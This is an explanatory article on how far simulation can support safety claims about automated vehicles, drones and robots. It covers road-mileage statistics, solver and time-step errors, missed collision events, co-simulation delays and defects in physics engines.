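# How far simulation can support safety claims about autonomous vehicles, robots and other cyber-physical systems

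## What simulation contributes to a safety argument

Simulation-based testing checks the software that controls a physical machine by running it against a computer model of the machine and its surroundings. Developers use it for driverless cars, drones, robot arms and spacecraft. These are all cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and controls physical equipment. For road vehicles, the system tested is usually an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the driving task in place of a human. Simulation can run an ADS through ten thousand versions of a child running into the road in one night, with slightly different speeds and distances, without endangering anyone.

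Some of this testing serves only to find faults, and an engineer can confirm a suspected fault by other means. The simulator must meet a higher standard when its results are used to support a claim that the system is safe. Such a claim is normally part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Some regulators now require one. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says its safety case describes the system, the methods and metrics for validating it, and the actual test results. Simulated results serve as evidence about a real vehicle, though often no real vehicle was involved in producing them.

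### The simulation loop

*A Roadmap for Simulation-Based Testing of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2024) defines a test by four elements: a subject, an environment, a task and an oracle. The subject is the software or machine being tested. The environment is, strictly, everything else in the universe, so whoever builds the test has to choose the small part worth modelling. The oracle is the rule that compares expected with actual behaviour and returns a pass or fail.

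Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a stationary obstacle 40 m ahead in its lane. The scenario consists of the road, the weather, the obstacle and the movements of any other traffic. The oracle is that the car must not touch the obstacle. After placing everything in its starting position, the simulator repeats four operations.

1. Sensor models compute what the car's cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) would register from the current position.
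2. The ADS processes those readings and issues a command to steer, brake or hold speed.
3. Actuator models convert the command into forces at the wheels, ideally with the lag of a real braking system.
4. A physics solver uses the forces to advance every position and speed by one time step, the interval of simulated time that one calculation covers. With a step of 0.01 s, a car at 20 m/s moves 0.2 m.

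Suppose the car reacts after 0.5 s and then brakes at 8 m/s². It covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m before braking begins and 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m while braking, so it stops in 35 m. Stopping takes 3 s, or 300 turns of the loop, and the verdict is a pass with 5 m to spare.

This is a closed-loop test because the car's braking changes what its sensors register next. In a replay of a recorded drive, by contrast, the software may command braking a second earlier than the original driver did, but the recording still shows the car approaching the obstacle at its original speed.

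### Model, software, hardware and vehicle in the loop

Engineers can swap real components into this loop, and they name the test after the components they swap in. The definitions below follow *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies on how simulated driving tests relate to real ones.

| Test type | Driving software | Computing hardware | Vehicle | Surroundings |
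|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | A model of the driving logic | Ordinary computer | Model | Model |
| Software-in-the-loop | Real | Ordinary computer | Model | Model |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Usually real | Real, such as the car's electronic control unit | Mostly model | Model |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real | Real | Real | Partly or wholly virtual |

In practice the labels are looser than this. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that the labels do not specify which components are simulated, so they describe each experiment by six components: the scenario, the other road users, perception, localisation (the estimate of the car's own position), actuation, and the computer with its driving software. One hardware-in-the-loop rig may feed synthetic images straight into the control unit while another points a real camera at a screen, so only the second could reveal a fault in the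 lens.

Testing with real components can reveal timing errors in a simulator's models. Suppose the car's brakes need 0.3 s to build up pressure, but the simulator's brake model responds instantly. The real car then travels another 6 m before it slows, needs 41 m to stop, and hits the obstacle at 4 m/s. The car would still pass a software-in-the-loop test that used this brake model, but a rig containing the physical brake system could expose the delay.

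Practitioners describe the same limit. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving at nine companies in six countries. Eight of them described in-the-loop testing at several levels, from models up to whole vehicles. They said software simulation may be enough for some functional behaviour but cannot expose hardware failures, delays and other physical effects. Test tracks add real sensors and vehicles under controlled conditions, and public roads add situations that the simulation may not contain. The interviews show that these companies treat virtual and physical tests as different kinds of evidence and do not expect one to replace the other. They cannot show how common any practice is, because there were only nine and seven were arranged through the researchers' own contacts.

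### Why road testing is not enough

A long enough record of real driving would make many of these modelling questions unimportant. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, calculated how long that record would have to be. Their benchmark was the death rate with human drivers in the US in 2013, when 32,719 people died on the roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven.

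Let R be the probability of driving one mile without a death. If the miles are independent, the probability of driving n of them in a row without a death is Rⁿ. Now imagine a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers, so that R = 1 − 0.0000000109. To claim with 95% confidence that a real fleet is at least as safe as that, its developer needs a clean run so long that the imaginary fleet would have only a 5% chance of matching it:

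Rⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) ≈ 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

That figure assumes that nobody dies during the test. A single death raises it to about 435 million miles by the same reasoning. To measure the fatality rate to within 20%, rather than only show that it is below a limit, Kalra and Paddock calculate that the fleet would have to be involved in about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Setting a limit on the rate of more frequent events takes much less driving. Americans suffered 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so by the same formula, showing that the fleet's injury rate is no higher would take only about four million miles without an injury.

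Google's test cars had driven roughly 1.3 million miles when the RAND report appeared. Waymo, which grew out of the Google project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. The Chinese outlet 观点新媒体 reported in *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026) that Alphabet's chief executive put Waymo's autonomous mileage above 300 million in October. Kothari reported in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla's robotaxis passed that mark in December, and that the company did not make clear whether the total includes supervised driving.

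Waymo's fleet has therefore driven about the distance required in the 2016 calculation, but those 275 million miles have to be free of deaths. Waymo publishes no separate count of fatal crashes and says it has still driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of them. The record is already strong for less rare outcomes. By the company's own comparison, its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

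The other difficulty, which more driving does not remove, is that the car keeps changing. Inferring safety from mileage assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used", as the dependability researcher Lorenzo Strigini notes in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Waymo's totals pool every software release since the service began, and they come from cities with no appreciable snowfall. A new release, or a first winter in a colder city, breaks the assumption. How much of the old record still counts depends on how much has changed, which cannot be determined from the mileage alone. If a developer restarted the count with each release, a fleet covering five million miles a week would need 55 weeks without a death to reach the 275 million miles, and by then the software would probably be out of date.

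Waymo uses the crash record to measure the effect of its service so far, but it uses its safety framework and safety case to decide whether a new release is fit for the road. It has to make that decision before the release accumulates miles on the road. Testing an unproven release in traffic would also expose other people to the failures the test is meant to find.

### From "passed in simulation" to "safe in use"

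Simulation can put each new release through rare and dangerous situations before it reaches the road. For example, Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the company's automated driving system in place of each driver. The system avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Road tests could not have produced these results, but whether they hold for real cars depends on the reality gap, the difference between what happens in simulation and in the corresponding physical situation.

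The gap can make a simulated result wrong in either direction. In the earlier example of the car with 40 m to stop, the simulator might assume a dry road when the real one is damp and allows braking at only 6 m/s². The real car then needs 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 m and hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s. The simulated result is a false pass, meaning that the real system fails where the simulated one succeeded. If the simulator assumes a damp road and the real one is dry, the simulated collision is a false alarm, a failure that would not occur in reality.

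False alarms waste engineers' time, but they tend to be discovered because engineers investigate failures and rarely investigate passes. A test programme can therefore get steadily better at removing false alarms without reducing its false passes, which are the errors that matter for a safety case. Both kinds of error occur in practice. In some experiments that Lambertenghi and colleagues review, failures found in simulation only partly recurred on the physical platform. In others, different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system.

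For a simulated pass to count as evidence that the real system is safe, five things have to be true.

- The solver computes its equations correctly. A simulator that advances in steps can miss an event that falls between two of them.
- The simulation software is sound. A defect in the collision check, for instance, could turn a crash into a pass with every equation solved perfectly.
- The models are accurate where the verdict depends on them. For the braking car that means tyre grip, brake delay and the distance at which the sensors pick up the obstacle.
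- The scenarios represent the conditions of use. A thousand passes on dry roads say little about ice.
- The statistics are valid, so that the step from a finite set of tests to a claim about a failure rate is justified.

Engineers check a simulator in two ways. In verification, they check whether the program solves its equations correctly and meets its specification. In validation, they compare its output with physical measurements to judge how well it matches reality for the intended use. The validation domain is the range of conditions in which they have made that comparison. Outside it, the accuracy of the models is an extrapolation. Credibility is the overall justification for relying on a simulator for a given decision, including how its developer manages it.

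Whether a simulator is accurate depends on what it is used for. Fidelity means how accurately a model reproduces chosen properties of the real thing. A simulator may reproduce images accurately but tyres poorly, and realistic images do not correct a wrong stopping distance. Researchers have only begun to work out which errors matter. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies, of which 61 reported measurements of more than one of sensor agreement, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. They caution that even those 61 do not establish which discrepancies between simulation and reality change a test's verdict.

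The statistical condition is easy to overlook because simulated miles accumulate so quickly. A developer could run 275 million of them without a death in far less than 12.5 years, and the formula would give the same 95% confidence, but only about the failure rate of the simulated car in simulated traffic. Developers also usually concentrate on hard cases rather than sample ordinary driving, so they have to convert the results back into a rate per mile. Suppose the system has a fatal collision in one of every hundred simulated runs of some dangerous manoeuvre by another driver, and that real cars meet this manoeuvre once in a million miles. This manoeuvre alone would then lead to one fatal collision per 100 million miles, which is close to the overall death rate with human drivers. If the manoeuvre is really ten times as common, the true rate is ten times as high, and no number of further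 simulated runs would reveal the mistake.

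## Time steps, solvers and missed events

A computer can evaluate the laws of motion only at separate moments, so a simulator replaces continuous motion with steps. At each step, its solver computes the accelerations, then applies an update rule to advance the simulation by a short interval, h. The difference between the resulting path and the exact solution of the same equations is the discretization error. This error would remain even if every model of tyres, brakes and sensors were perfect, and it can be large enough to reverse the verdict of a safety test.

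### Stopping distance in steps

The simplest update rule, explicit Euler, moves the car through the whole step at the speed it had at the start:

new position = old position + h × old speed, and new speed = old speed + h × acceleration.

Semi-implicit Euler computes the new speed first and uses that to move the car:

new speed = old speed + h × acceleration, and new position = old position + h × new speed.

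According to the documentation of MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robotics, the semi-implicit rule is standard in physics simulation and strictly better than the explicit rule, which MuJoCo does not offer. The semi-implicit rule is also the default in DART, another robotics engine, according to DART's *Numerical Methods Primer*.

The car from the earlier example, braking from 20 m/s at 8 m/s², is now simulated with a coarse step of 0.1 s. It stops in 2.5 s, or 25 steps, and the true braking distance is 25 m. Explicit Euler gives 26 m because it ignores the slowing within each step. Semi-implicit Euler gives 24 m because it applies all of that slowing at the start of the step. Both methods are off by 8 × 0.1² / 2 = 0.04 m per step, which adds up to 1 m over 25 steps.

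If the obstacle is 34.5 m away, the car covers 10 m before braking begins and has 24.5 m left, so the real car hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 8 × 24.5) ≈ 2.8 m/s. The semi-implicit simulation stops the car after 34 m, half a metre short of the obstacle, and returns a false pass. Explicit Euler returns a false alarm when the obstacle is 35.5 m away. The semi-implicit rule is the more widely used of the two, and for braking it errs on the dangerous side.

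With the obstacle at 40 m, as in the original example, an error of 1 m would not change the result, because the car has 5 m to spare. But engineers looking for a system's limits choose tests that it only just passes or fails, where an error of 1 m could change the result.

Repeating a simulation with a smaller time step reveals the error caused by the step size without any physical measurement, so it is a basic check when engineers verify a simulator. Halving the step cuts the error of each step to a quarter and doubles the number of steps, so the total error halves.

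| Time step | Explicit Euler | Semi-implicit Euler |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 26 m | 24 m |
| 0.05 s | 25.5 m | 24.5 m |
| 0.01 s | 25.1 m | 24.9 m |

Because the error shrinks in proportion to the time step, two runs are enough to estimate the answer for an infinitely small step. Halving the step from 0.1 s to 0.05 s raised the semi-implicit result by 0.5 m to 24.5 m, so the remaining error should also be 0.5 m. Extrapolation gives 24.5 + 0.5 = 25 m, which is exact in this case.

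Extrapolation can also make an estimate worse. Suppose the car reacts after 0.53 s, but the simulator can apply the brakes only at the end of a step. The true stopping distance is 10.6 + 25 = 35.6 m. With 0.1 s steps, braking starts at 0.6 s and the total is 12 + 24 = 36 m. With 0.05 s steps, it starts at 0.55 s and the total is 11 + 24.5 = 35.5 m. Extrapolating from these two results gives 35 m, which is less accurate than the 0.05 s result. The error in the braking delay depends on where the step boundaries fall, so it does not shrink regularly as the steps get shorter.

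Simulators often use different time steps for different tasks. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, users commonly advance the world by 0.05 s at a time, while the physics engine divides that interval into substeps of at most 0.01 s. CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step* includes a test with progressively longer substeps, in which a velocity that should stay constant began to deviate once the substeps exceeded 0.01 s. Epic Games' *physics sub stepping in unreal engine* explains that the engine caps the number of substeps in a frame. A frame of 2 s with a substep limit of 0.025 s would need 80 substeps. If the cap is lower, the engine makes each substep longer than the limit, so the physics becomes less accurate when the computer is running slowly.

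When a simulation runs alongside real hardware, each step must also be computed within the time it represents. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a detailed vehicle model running with 0.8 ms steps. A step took about 0.15 ms to compute, including data recording, which left a wide margin for slower steps.

### Higher-order and adaptive solvers

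A solver can also reduce the error by evaluating the acceleration several times within a step. In the braking example, moving the car at the average of its old and new speeds gives exactly 25 m, because the speed falls at a constant rate. Real braking is less regular, so some error remains. The fourth-order Runge–Kutta method combines four evaluations per step. For smooth motion, halving the step divides its error by about 16, compared with about 2 for Euler's method. For systems that conserve energy, MuJoCo's developers found this method more stable and accurate than their single-step methods, even when those took steps a quarter as long, which requires the same amount of computing.

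Adaptive solvers adjust the step size during the simulation. *Computing Flowpipe of Nonlinear Hybrid Systems with Numerical Methods* (Bouissou, Mimram and Chapoutot, 2013) describes a common one, ODE23. At each step, it makes two estimates of the new state, one more accurate than the other, and uses their difference as the error. If the error is below a tolerance set by the user, the solver accepts the step and multiplies its size by the cube root of the tolerance divided by the error to get the next step size. For example, if the error is one-eighth of the tolerance, the step size doubles. If the error is too large, the solver rejects the step and tries again with half the step size.

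The solver's tolerance limits the estimated error of each step, but not the error that accumulates over a whole run. The estimate is reliable only while the motion is smooth.

### Stiffness and rounding

Some models include a process much faster than the motion being tested. Their equations are stiff and can force a solver to take tiny steps. Suppose the car's deceleration w approaches the commanded 8 m/s² with a time constant of 0.04 s, so w changes at a rate of (8 − w) / 0.04. The real brake reaches 92% of the commanded value within 0.1 s.

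Explicit Euler with a step of 0.1 s multiplies the remaining difference by 1 − 0.1/0.04 = −1.5 at each step. Starting from zero, the computed deceleration goes to 20, −10, 35 and −32.5 m/s². The simulated car alternately brakes and accelerates, and the swings grow with each step. The calculation settles only if the step is shorter than twice the time constant, here 0.08 s.

Implicit Euler avoids the problem by using the rate of change at the end of the step, which means solving an equation for the value there. It gives 5.7, 7.3 and 7.8 m/s², rising too slowly at first but approaching 8 m/s².

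Springs and contacts also limit the time step. According to MuJoCo's documentation, explicit integration is stable only for steps below roughly h = 2/ω, where ω is the highest natural frequency in the model, in radians per second. A 40 kg wheel on a tyre with a stiffness of 200,000 N/m has ω ≈ 71, so the step must stay below about 0.028 s even if the manoeuvre lasts many seconds. The step size also affects controllers, and DART's developers warn that many control gains that are stable with steps of 1/1000 s are unstable at 1/60 s.

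An unstable run usually produces absurd numbers, which engineers notice. Stable but inaccurate runs are harder to spot. One of MuJoCo's example pendulums quickly diverges under the simulator's basic integrators. Under an implicit integrator, it remains stable but gradually loses energy that a frictionless pendulum would keep. An integrator that the developers introduced in September 2026 can handle stiff springs at time steps far beyond the usual limit, but it also adds damping. In a safety test, artificial damping could suppress a real oscillation, such as a drone shaking under a badly tuned controller, and turn a failure into a pass.

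Very small time steps also cause rounding errors, because computers store most decimal fractions inexactly. In standard double precision, which keeps about 16 digits, adding 0.1 ten times gives 0.9999999999999999. If a pedestrian is meant to walk into the road when the clock reaches 1 s, a simulator that counts time by adding 0.1 s steps triggers the movement one step late, when a car at 20 m/s has travelled another 2 m.

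Single precision keeps only about seven significant digits. At 10 km from the origin of the map, the closest positions it can represent are about 1 mm apart. A car travelling at 1 m/s moves 0.1 mm in a step of 0.0001 s, and the computer rounds that movement to zero, so the car never moves. Rounding can also make repeated runs differ, because adding the same numbers in a different order may change the last digit.

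### Events between steps

A collision, a brake switching on or a foot touching the ground changes the motion abruptly. To find when such an event occurs, the solver monitors a guard, a quantity that reaches zero at that moment. For the car, the guard is the distance to the obstacle. The moment when the guard passes through zero is called a zero-crossing. Zhang, Yeddanapudi and Mosterman describe the usual procedure in *Zero-Crossing Location and Detection Algorithms For Hybrid System Simulation*. All three worked at MathWorks, which makes the simulation program Simulink.

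1. The solver takes a trial step with the old equations, as if no event had occurred.
2. It compares the sign of the guard at the start and end of the step. If the sign has changed, there was a crossing in between.
3. It narrows down the time of the crossing. In bisection, it halves the interval and keeps the half in which the sign changes.
4. It advances to just before the crossing, restarts just after it, and continues with the new equations.

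For the obstacle at 34.5 m, an accurate solver computes a gap of 0.14 m at 2.1 s after braking begins and −0.14 m at 2.2 s. At the midpoint, 2.15 s, the gap is −0.01 m, so contact came earlier. At 2.125 s the gap is 0.06 m, so contact came between 2.125 s and 2.15 s. Halving the original interval 17 times in total locates the contact to within a microsecond.

The solver searches for an event only when the guard's sign differs between the start and end of a step. If the guard crosses zero twice within a step, or any even number of times, its sign is the same at both ends and the solver misses the crossings.

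In an example from *Frequency Automata* (Kim, Malik and Roop, 2025), a controller should keep an autonomous vehicle's steering wheel between two limits by reversing it whenever the cosine of its angle passes 0.99 or −0.99. Simulink missed a crossing even with an error tolerance of 10⁻¹², and the angle ran past the limit. Tightening the tolerance further did not help. Fixing the step at 0.01 s worked, but took 5,000 steps instead of 62.

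Such a strict tolerance failed because it limits only the error in the calculated motion. The wheel turns at a constant rate between reversals, so the solver can calculate its angle accurately with very long steps. At 4 radians per second, the cosine of the angle stays above 0.99 for only about 0.07 s at a time, and a longer step can skip that interval. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the guard usually has no effect on the continuous motion, so a solver that monitors only the motion does not shorten its steps for the guard.

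One remedy is to check the guard at several extra points within each step. This takes relatively little computing and makes a missed event less likely, but doesn't rule it out. Another is to include the guard in the solver's error control, which takes more computing. Kim and colleagues track the approach to the guard as an angle on a circle. Their method needed only 38 steps for the steering wheel, but it requires the values that trigger each switch to be known before the run.

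Combining two models that were tested separately can also reveal a missed event. Zhang and colleagues describe a guard that crosses zero twice in one step, so the solver misses the crossings when the model runs alone. In the combined model, an event elsewhere makes the solver search the same interval and find a crossing it had missed, which changes the component's behaviour even though the component itself is unchanged.

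Tangential contact is even harder to detect. If the obstacle stands exactly 35 m away, the car stops as it touches it. The gap reaches zero without becoming negative, so there is no sign change at any step length. Monitoring the rate at which the gap closes would help, since that rate reaches zero at the closest approach, but whether the simulator reports contact still depends on the slightest numerical error. A more useful oracle than a simple pass or fail records the smallest gap and treats the result as undecided if that gap is smaller than the numerical error.

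### A drone and a cable

Physics engines built for games often check for collisions only at the end of each time step. The default step in the Unity game engine is 0.02 s, according to *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021). Suppose a drone 15 cm long flies at 10 m/s straight at a cable 2 cm thick. The drone overlaps the cable for 17 cm of travel, from when its nose reaches the near side until its tail leaves the far side. It advances 20 cm per step, so the engine can miss the collision.

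The simulator checks the drone's position at the end of each step, which is every 20 cm. If the starting position is random, the chance that one of these checks falls within the 17 cm is 17/20, or 85%. In the other 15% of runs, the simulated drone flies through the cable and the test wrongly records a pass. At 20 m/s, the drone advances 40 cm per step and the simulator misses more than half of the collisions. At the original speed with a step of 0.01 s, it misses none.

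Varying the starting position by a few centimetres would expose the problem, but repeating one of these tests from the same position does not, because the drone lands on the same side of the cable every time.

Developers can instead switch on continuous collision detection, which checks for contact along the object's path between the two positions. NVIDIA's *Physics Simulation Fundamentals*, a tutorial for the robot simulator Isaac Sim, demonstrates the fault with an object that falls through a platform. To prevent this, the user has to enable continuous detection for both the scene and the object. Objects do not fall through the ground in that simulator, because a force field pushes them back out, so a successful drop onto the ground does not show that a thin obstacle would also stop the object.

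Unity's sweep method calculates the time of impact from an object's current velocity, which requires extra computation. A straight sweep may still miss a drone's rotor arm that swings into a cable as the drone turns.

### Endless and simultaneous events

Event detection can fail on a bouncing ball even if the solver never steps over a bounce. Suppose a ball is dropped from 3 m and keeps 70% of its speed at each bounce. The first fall takes 0.78 s, the flight after the first bounce takes 1.09 s, and each later flight lasts 70% as long as the one before. These times add up to about 4.43 s, so the ideal ball bounces infinitely many times in that period. This is called Zeno behaviour. Real balls come to rest, but many contact models have no rule for rest.

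In the bouncing-ball example that accompanies MathWorks' *Zero-Crossing Detection*, Simulink's basic algorithm halts with an error after 1,000 consecutive zero crossings, about 20.36 s into the run. An adaptive algorithm stops pinpointing the bounces when they come too close together, and the run continues with the ball almost at rest. That worked for the ball, but MathWorks reports a different example on its blog in which the same adaptive algorithm switched off detection for one block, took larger steps and produced inaccurate results.

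*Hybrid Simulation Safety* (Broman, 2017) simulated the 3 m ball drop in OpenModelica, a free simulation program, and the ball fell through the floor. The program places each bounce slightly below floor level, and the ball has to rise a little above floor level before the program can detect another crossing. The last bounce was less than a billionth of a unit high, which was too low for this, so the program triggered no further bounce and the ball kept falling.

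Broman treats the infinite bouncing in this run as a property of the model and the fall through the floor as a simulator error. To classify the error, he borrows a distinction from programming languages between trapped errors, which stop the program or trigger a special routine, and untrapped errors, which let it continue and produce a wrong result. By that standard, Simulink's halt is the safer outcome, since a test that ends in an error message cannot count as a pass.

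Simultaneous events cause another untrapped error. Broman simulated a ball of mass 2 at rest, with two balls of mass 1 rolling towards it from opposite sides at equal speed. By symmetry, the middle ball should stay where it is. The model contained a separate rule for each collision, and both rules set the middle ball's speed. OpenModelica applied them in the order they appeared in the file, so the later rule overwrote the earlier one. The middle ball moved left and passed through one of the others. When Broman swapped the two rules, it moved right.

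Every run of the same file gives the same answer, so repeating the test would not reveal the fault. The model leaves the outcome open and the simulator picks one arbitrarily, which Broman calls accidental determinism. The outcome it picked also violated conservation of momentum, because the balls' total momentum was zero before the collision but not after it.

His proposed zero-crossing detector would trap such errors by monitoring three levels, which for the bouncing ball are the floor and depths of 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁸ units.

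- When the ball reaches the floor, it bounces as usual.
- At 10⁻⁸ below the floor the simulation enters a state that Broman calls limbo. An error is about to occur, and the model has a chance to prevent it, here by setting the ball's speed and acceleration to zero.
- At 2 × 10⁻⁸ the simulator stops and reports an error.

The simulation also stops if two events are simultaneous, meaning that they fall within a set tolerance of each other, and the model has no rule for that case.

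Broman tested the idea on small examples in two modelling tools and notes that practical use would require building it into the modelling languages. The idea works for the ball because the ball keeps falling until it has passed every level. It would not, by itself, detect the event in the drone and cable example, because the guard goes below all three levels and comes back within one step, crossing each level an even number of times.

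### Exchanging values between simulators

Few driving simulations run on one solver, because developers often combine a vehicle model from one program with an engine model or traffic from another. In such a co-simulation, each program advances in its own small time steps h and exchanges values with the others only at longer intervals H. Between exchanges, it normally treats the values it received as constant.

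If a traffic simulator sends the position of another car every 0.1 s and that car is travelling at 15 m/s, the last position received is wrong by up to 1.5 m before the next one arrives. Reducing the solver's time step, h, does not reduce this error. *CHOPtrey* (Ben Khaled-El Feki, Duval and colleagues, 2018) gives the total error as the sum of a term that shrinks with hᵖ, where p is the order of the solver, and a term proportional to the exchange interval, H. When H is much larger than h, the second term dominates, and a better solver hardly improves the result.

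Extrapolation can reduce the delay error. If the receiving program extrapolates the other car's position at a constant 15 m/s, its estimate is exact until the car changes speed. If the car begins to brake at 8 m/s² just after an exchange, the estimate is wrong by 8 × 0.1² / 2 = 0.04 m at the next one. Halving H reduces this error to 0.01 m, because the error of a straight-line extrapolation is proportional to H². With a curve fitted through three past values, the error would be proportional to H³.

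Those improvements apply to smooth signals. If a brake command jumps from 0 to 8 m/s² between two exchanges, a straight line through the two values predicts 16 m/s² at the next, which was never commanded. Extrapolation can also fail for stiff models. Ben Khaled-El Feki and colleagues therefore choose the formula according to the pattern of recent values, a method they developed on a model of a combustion engine. Extrapolation is least dependable in emergency manoeuvres because they are full of abrupt changes.

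Splitting a model can also create delays that the original did not have. If a brake model needs the current wheel speed and the wheel model needs the current brake force, neither can run first, so one has to use an old value. Extra delay in a control loop can make a stable vehicle appear to oscillate.

The driving software is one of the programs in this exchange, and its clock may differ from the simulator's. In one experiment in *First-principles Based 3D Virtual Simulation Testing for Discovering SOTIF Corner Cases* (2024), heavy sensor calculations made CARLA run slower than real time. The control software used the computer's clock, so it issued throttle commands far too often in simulated time. After the researchers synchronised the clocks, a one-step delay remained.

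Synchronisation can also hide delays in the driving software. In CARLA's synchronous mode, the simulated world pauses until the software has finished its calculation. If the software needs 0.12 s to process an image, the simulated car does not move during that time, but a real car at 20 m/s would travel 2.4 m. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) corrects for this: if a calculation takes longer than a step, the simulated car keeps its previous steering and braking commands until the new ones would have been ready. Without such a correction, a pass in synchronous mode is based on the assumption that the car's computer is infinitely fast.

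### Enclosing the true trajectory

Guaranteed integration returns a range that is certain to contain the exact solution, whereas an ordinary solver returns one approximate path. It applies the solver's formula to sets of values instead of single numbers, then widens the result by an upper limit on the discretization and rounding errors of each step. In the braking example, explicit Euler overstates the movement in each step by at most 0.04 m if the deceleration never exceeds 8 m/s². This adds up to at most 1 m over 25 steps, so the true distance is between 25 and 26 m.

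The starting values can be ranges too. Suppose the car's speed is between 19.5 and 20.5 m/s and its deceleration is between 7.5 and 8.5 m/s². With a reaction time of 0.5 s, its stopping distance is then between 32.1 and 38.3 m, so no car in these ranges hits an obstacle 40 m away. This calculation covers every combination of speed and deceleration in the ranges, whereas ordinary simulations could test thousands of combinations and still leave gaps between them. Reachability analysis achieves the same coverage for more complicated systems by enclosing all the states that the system can reach within a given time. If the enclosure never touches an unsafe state, the model is safe during that time for every starting value in the range.

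Keeping the enclosure narrow is difficult. In simple interval arithmetic, if x lies between 0 and 1, x − x gives the range −1 to 1, because the method treats the two x's as unrelated. Over many steps, the ranges can grow until they include states the system could never reach, and the analysis can no longer exclude a collision. Bouissou and colleagues reduce this effect in their tool, HySon, by recording which uncertainties the variables share, so that x − x is zero. Multiplication still adds new uncertainty terms, which the tool must carry through later steps.

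Events complicate the calculation further, because part of the set may have reached a guard while the rest has not. The method therefore has to enclose all the possible times of the event as well as the states that follow it. HySon does this with a guaranteed version of the zero-crossing search, but its analysis assumes a finite number of events and so excludes Zeno behaviour.

Another approach divides the possible states into regions and replaces the equations in each region with simpler linear ones. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of variables. A basic drone model has 12 variables, three each for position, orientation, velocity and rotation rate. Dividing the range of each into ten intervals gives 10¹² regions, and modelling wind, sensors or software would add more.

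These methods also need the equations in a form that lets them calculate error limits. That is realistic for a braking controller or a simple flight model, but much harder for a full driving simulation with rendered camera images and neural networks that interpret them. A proof about the smaller model can still support a safety case, but it depends on that model's assumptions about the brakes and the road.

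## Defects and non-determinism in simulation software

A simulator with accurate equations and a small enough time step can still give the wrong test result. The program may contain a bug, or it may give different results when an engineer runs the same test twice. Both problems often appear when the physics engine handles contact between simulated objects.

### Contact and friction

At each time step, the engine searches for pairs of objects that touch or overlap. It then has to find forces that keep them apart. Perfectly rigid objects obey three conditions at every point of contact:

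- The gap is never negative, so the objects do not overlap.
- The force is never negative, so surfaces can push each other but not pull.
- The gap times the force is zero, so a force acts only once the gap has closed.

Friction adds a force along the contact surface. By Coulomb's law, this force is at most μ times the force pressing the surfaces together, where μ is the coefficient of friction. The surfaces stick as long as a force within this limit can hold them. Once they slide, friction stays at the limit and opposes the sliding.

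Contact forces are hard to calculate because every contact affects the others. Each contact can separate, stick or slide, so ten contacts have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible combinations. The rules for rigid contact also do not determine how a table shares its weight among four legs, and some arrangements with friction have no solution.

Physics engines therefore relax the physical laws. *PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) lists several approaches used in current engines, including linear equations, compliant contacts and position-based methods. Nonlinear equations follow the laws more closely than linear ones but need more computation.

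A physics engine with compliant contacts lets objects overlap slightly and pushes them apart like a spring. If the spring has a stiffness of 100,000 N/m, a 10 kg robot standing on the floor sinks about 1 mm into it. A spring 100 times stiffer would reduce this to 0.01 mm but also cut the longest stable time step from about 0.02 s to 0.002 s.

Engines that use linear equations usually simplify friction too. The real limit on the friction force is the same in every direction, so it forms a circle on a diagram, but the engine replaces the circle with a polygon. For example, a 10 kg box on a floor with μ = 0.5 should start to slide at a push of 49 N in any direction. If the engine applies this limit separately to the north–south and east–west parts of the force, the box withstands a diagonal push of up to 69 N. A robot pushing with 60 N could then move the box north but not northeast.

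A position-based engine moves overlapping objects apart and calculates their velocity from the distance moved. If a test starts with a 1 cm overlap and the engine removes it in one 0.01 s step, the object moves away at 1 m/s unless the engine corrects for this.

Engineers can allow for approximations like these when the documentation describes them. They cannot allow for a bug that nobody has noticed.

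### Finding bugs with physical laws

Physics engines are hard to test because there is usually no correct answer to compare their output with. A disagreement between two engines doesn't prove that either has a bug, since they may use different material models or update rules. Xiao and colleagues built a testing tool, PHYFU, that checks an engine's output against a physical law instead.

They tested Google's Brax, NVIDIA's Warp, Stanford's Nimble and Taichi, which began at MIT. All four can run a simulation and calculate gradients, which describe how a small change in the initial state would change the final state. Developers use gradients to train robot controllers.

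In a deterministic, non-chaotic system without friction, only one initial state can lead to a given final state if the external forces are fixed. Friction breaks this rule because a box that has slid to a stop may have started fast from far away or slowly from nearby. PHYFU uses the rule in four steps.

1. It simulates a starting state and records the final state.
2. It changes the starting state slightly and simulates again.
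3. It uses the engine's gradients to adjust the changed start, aiming to make both runs end in the same state.
4. If the final states never come together, the gradients are wrong. If they match while the starting states still differ, the forward simulation is wrong.

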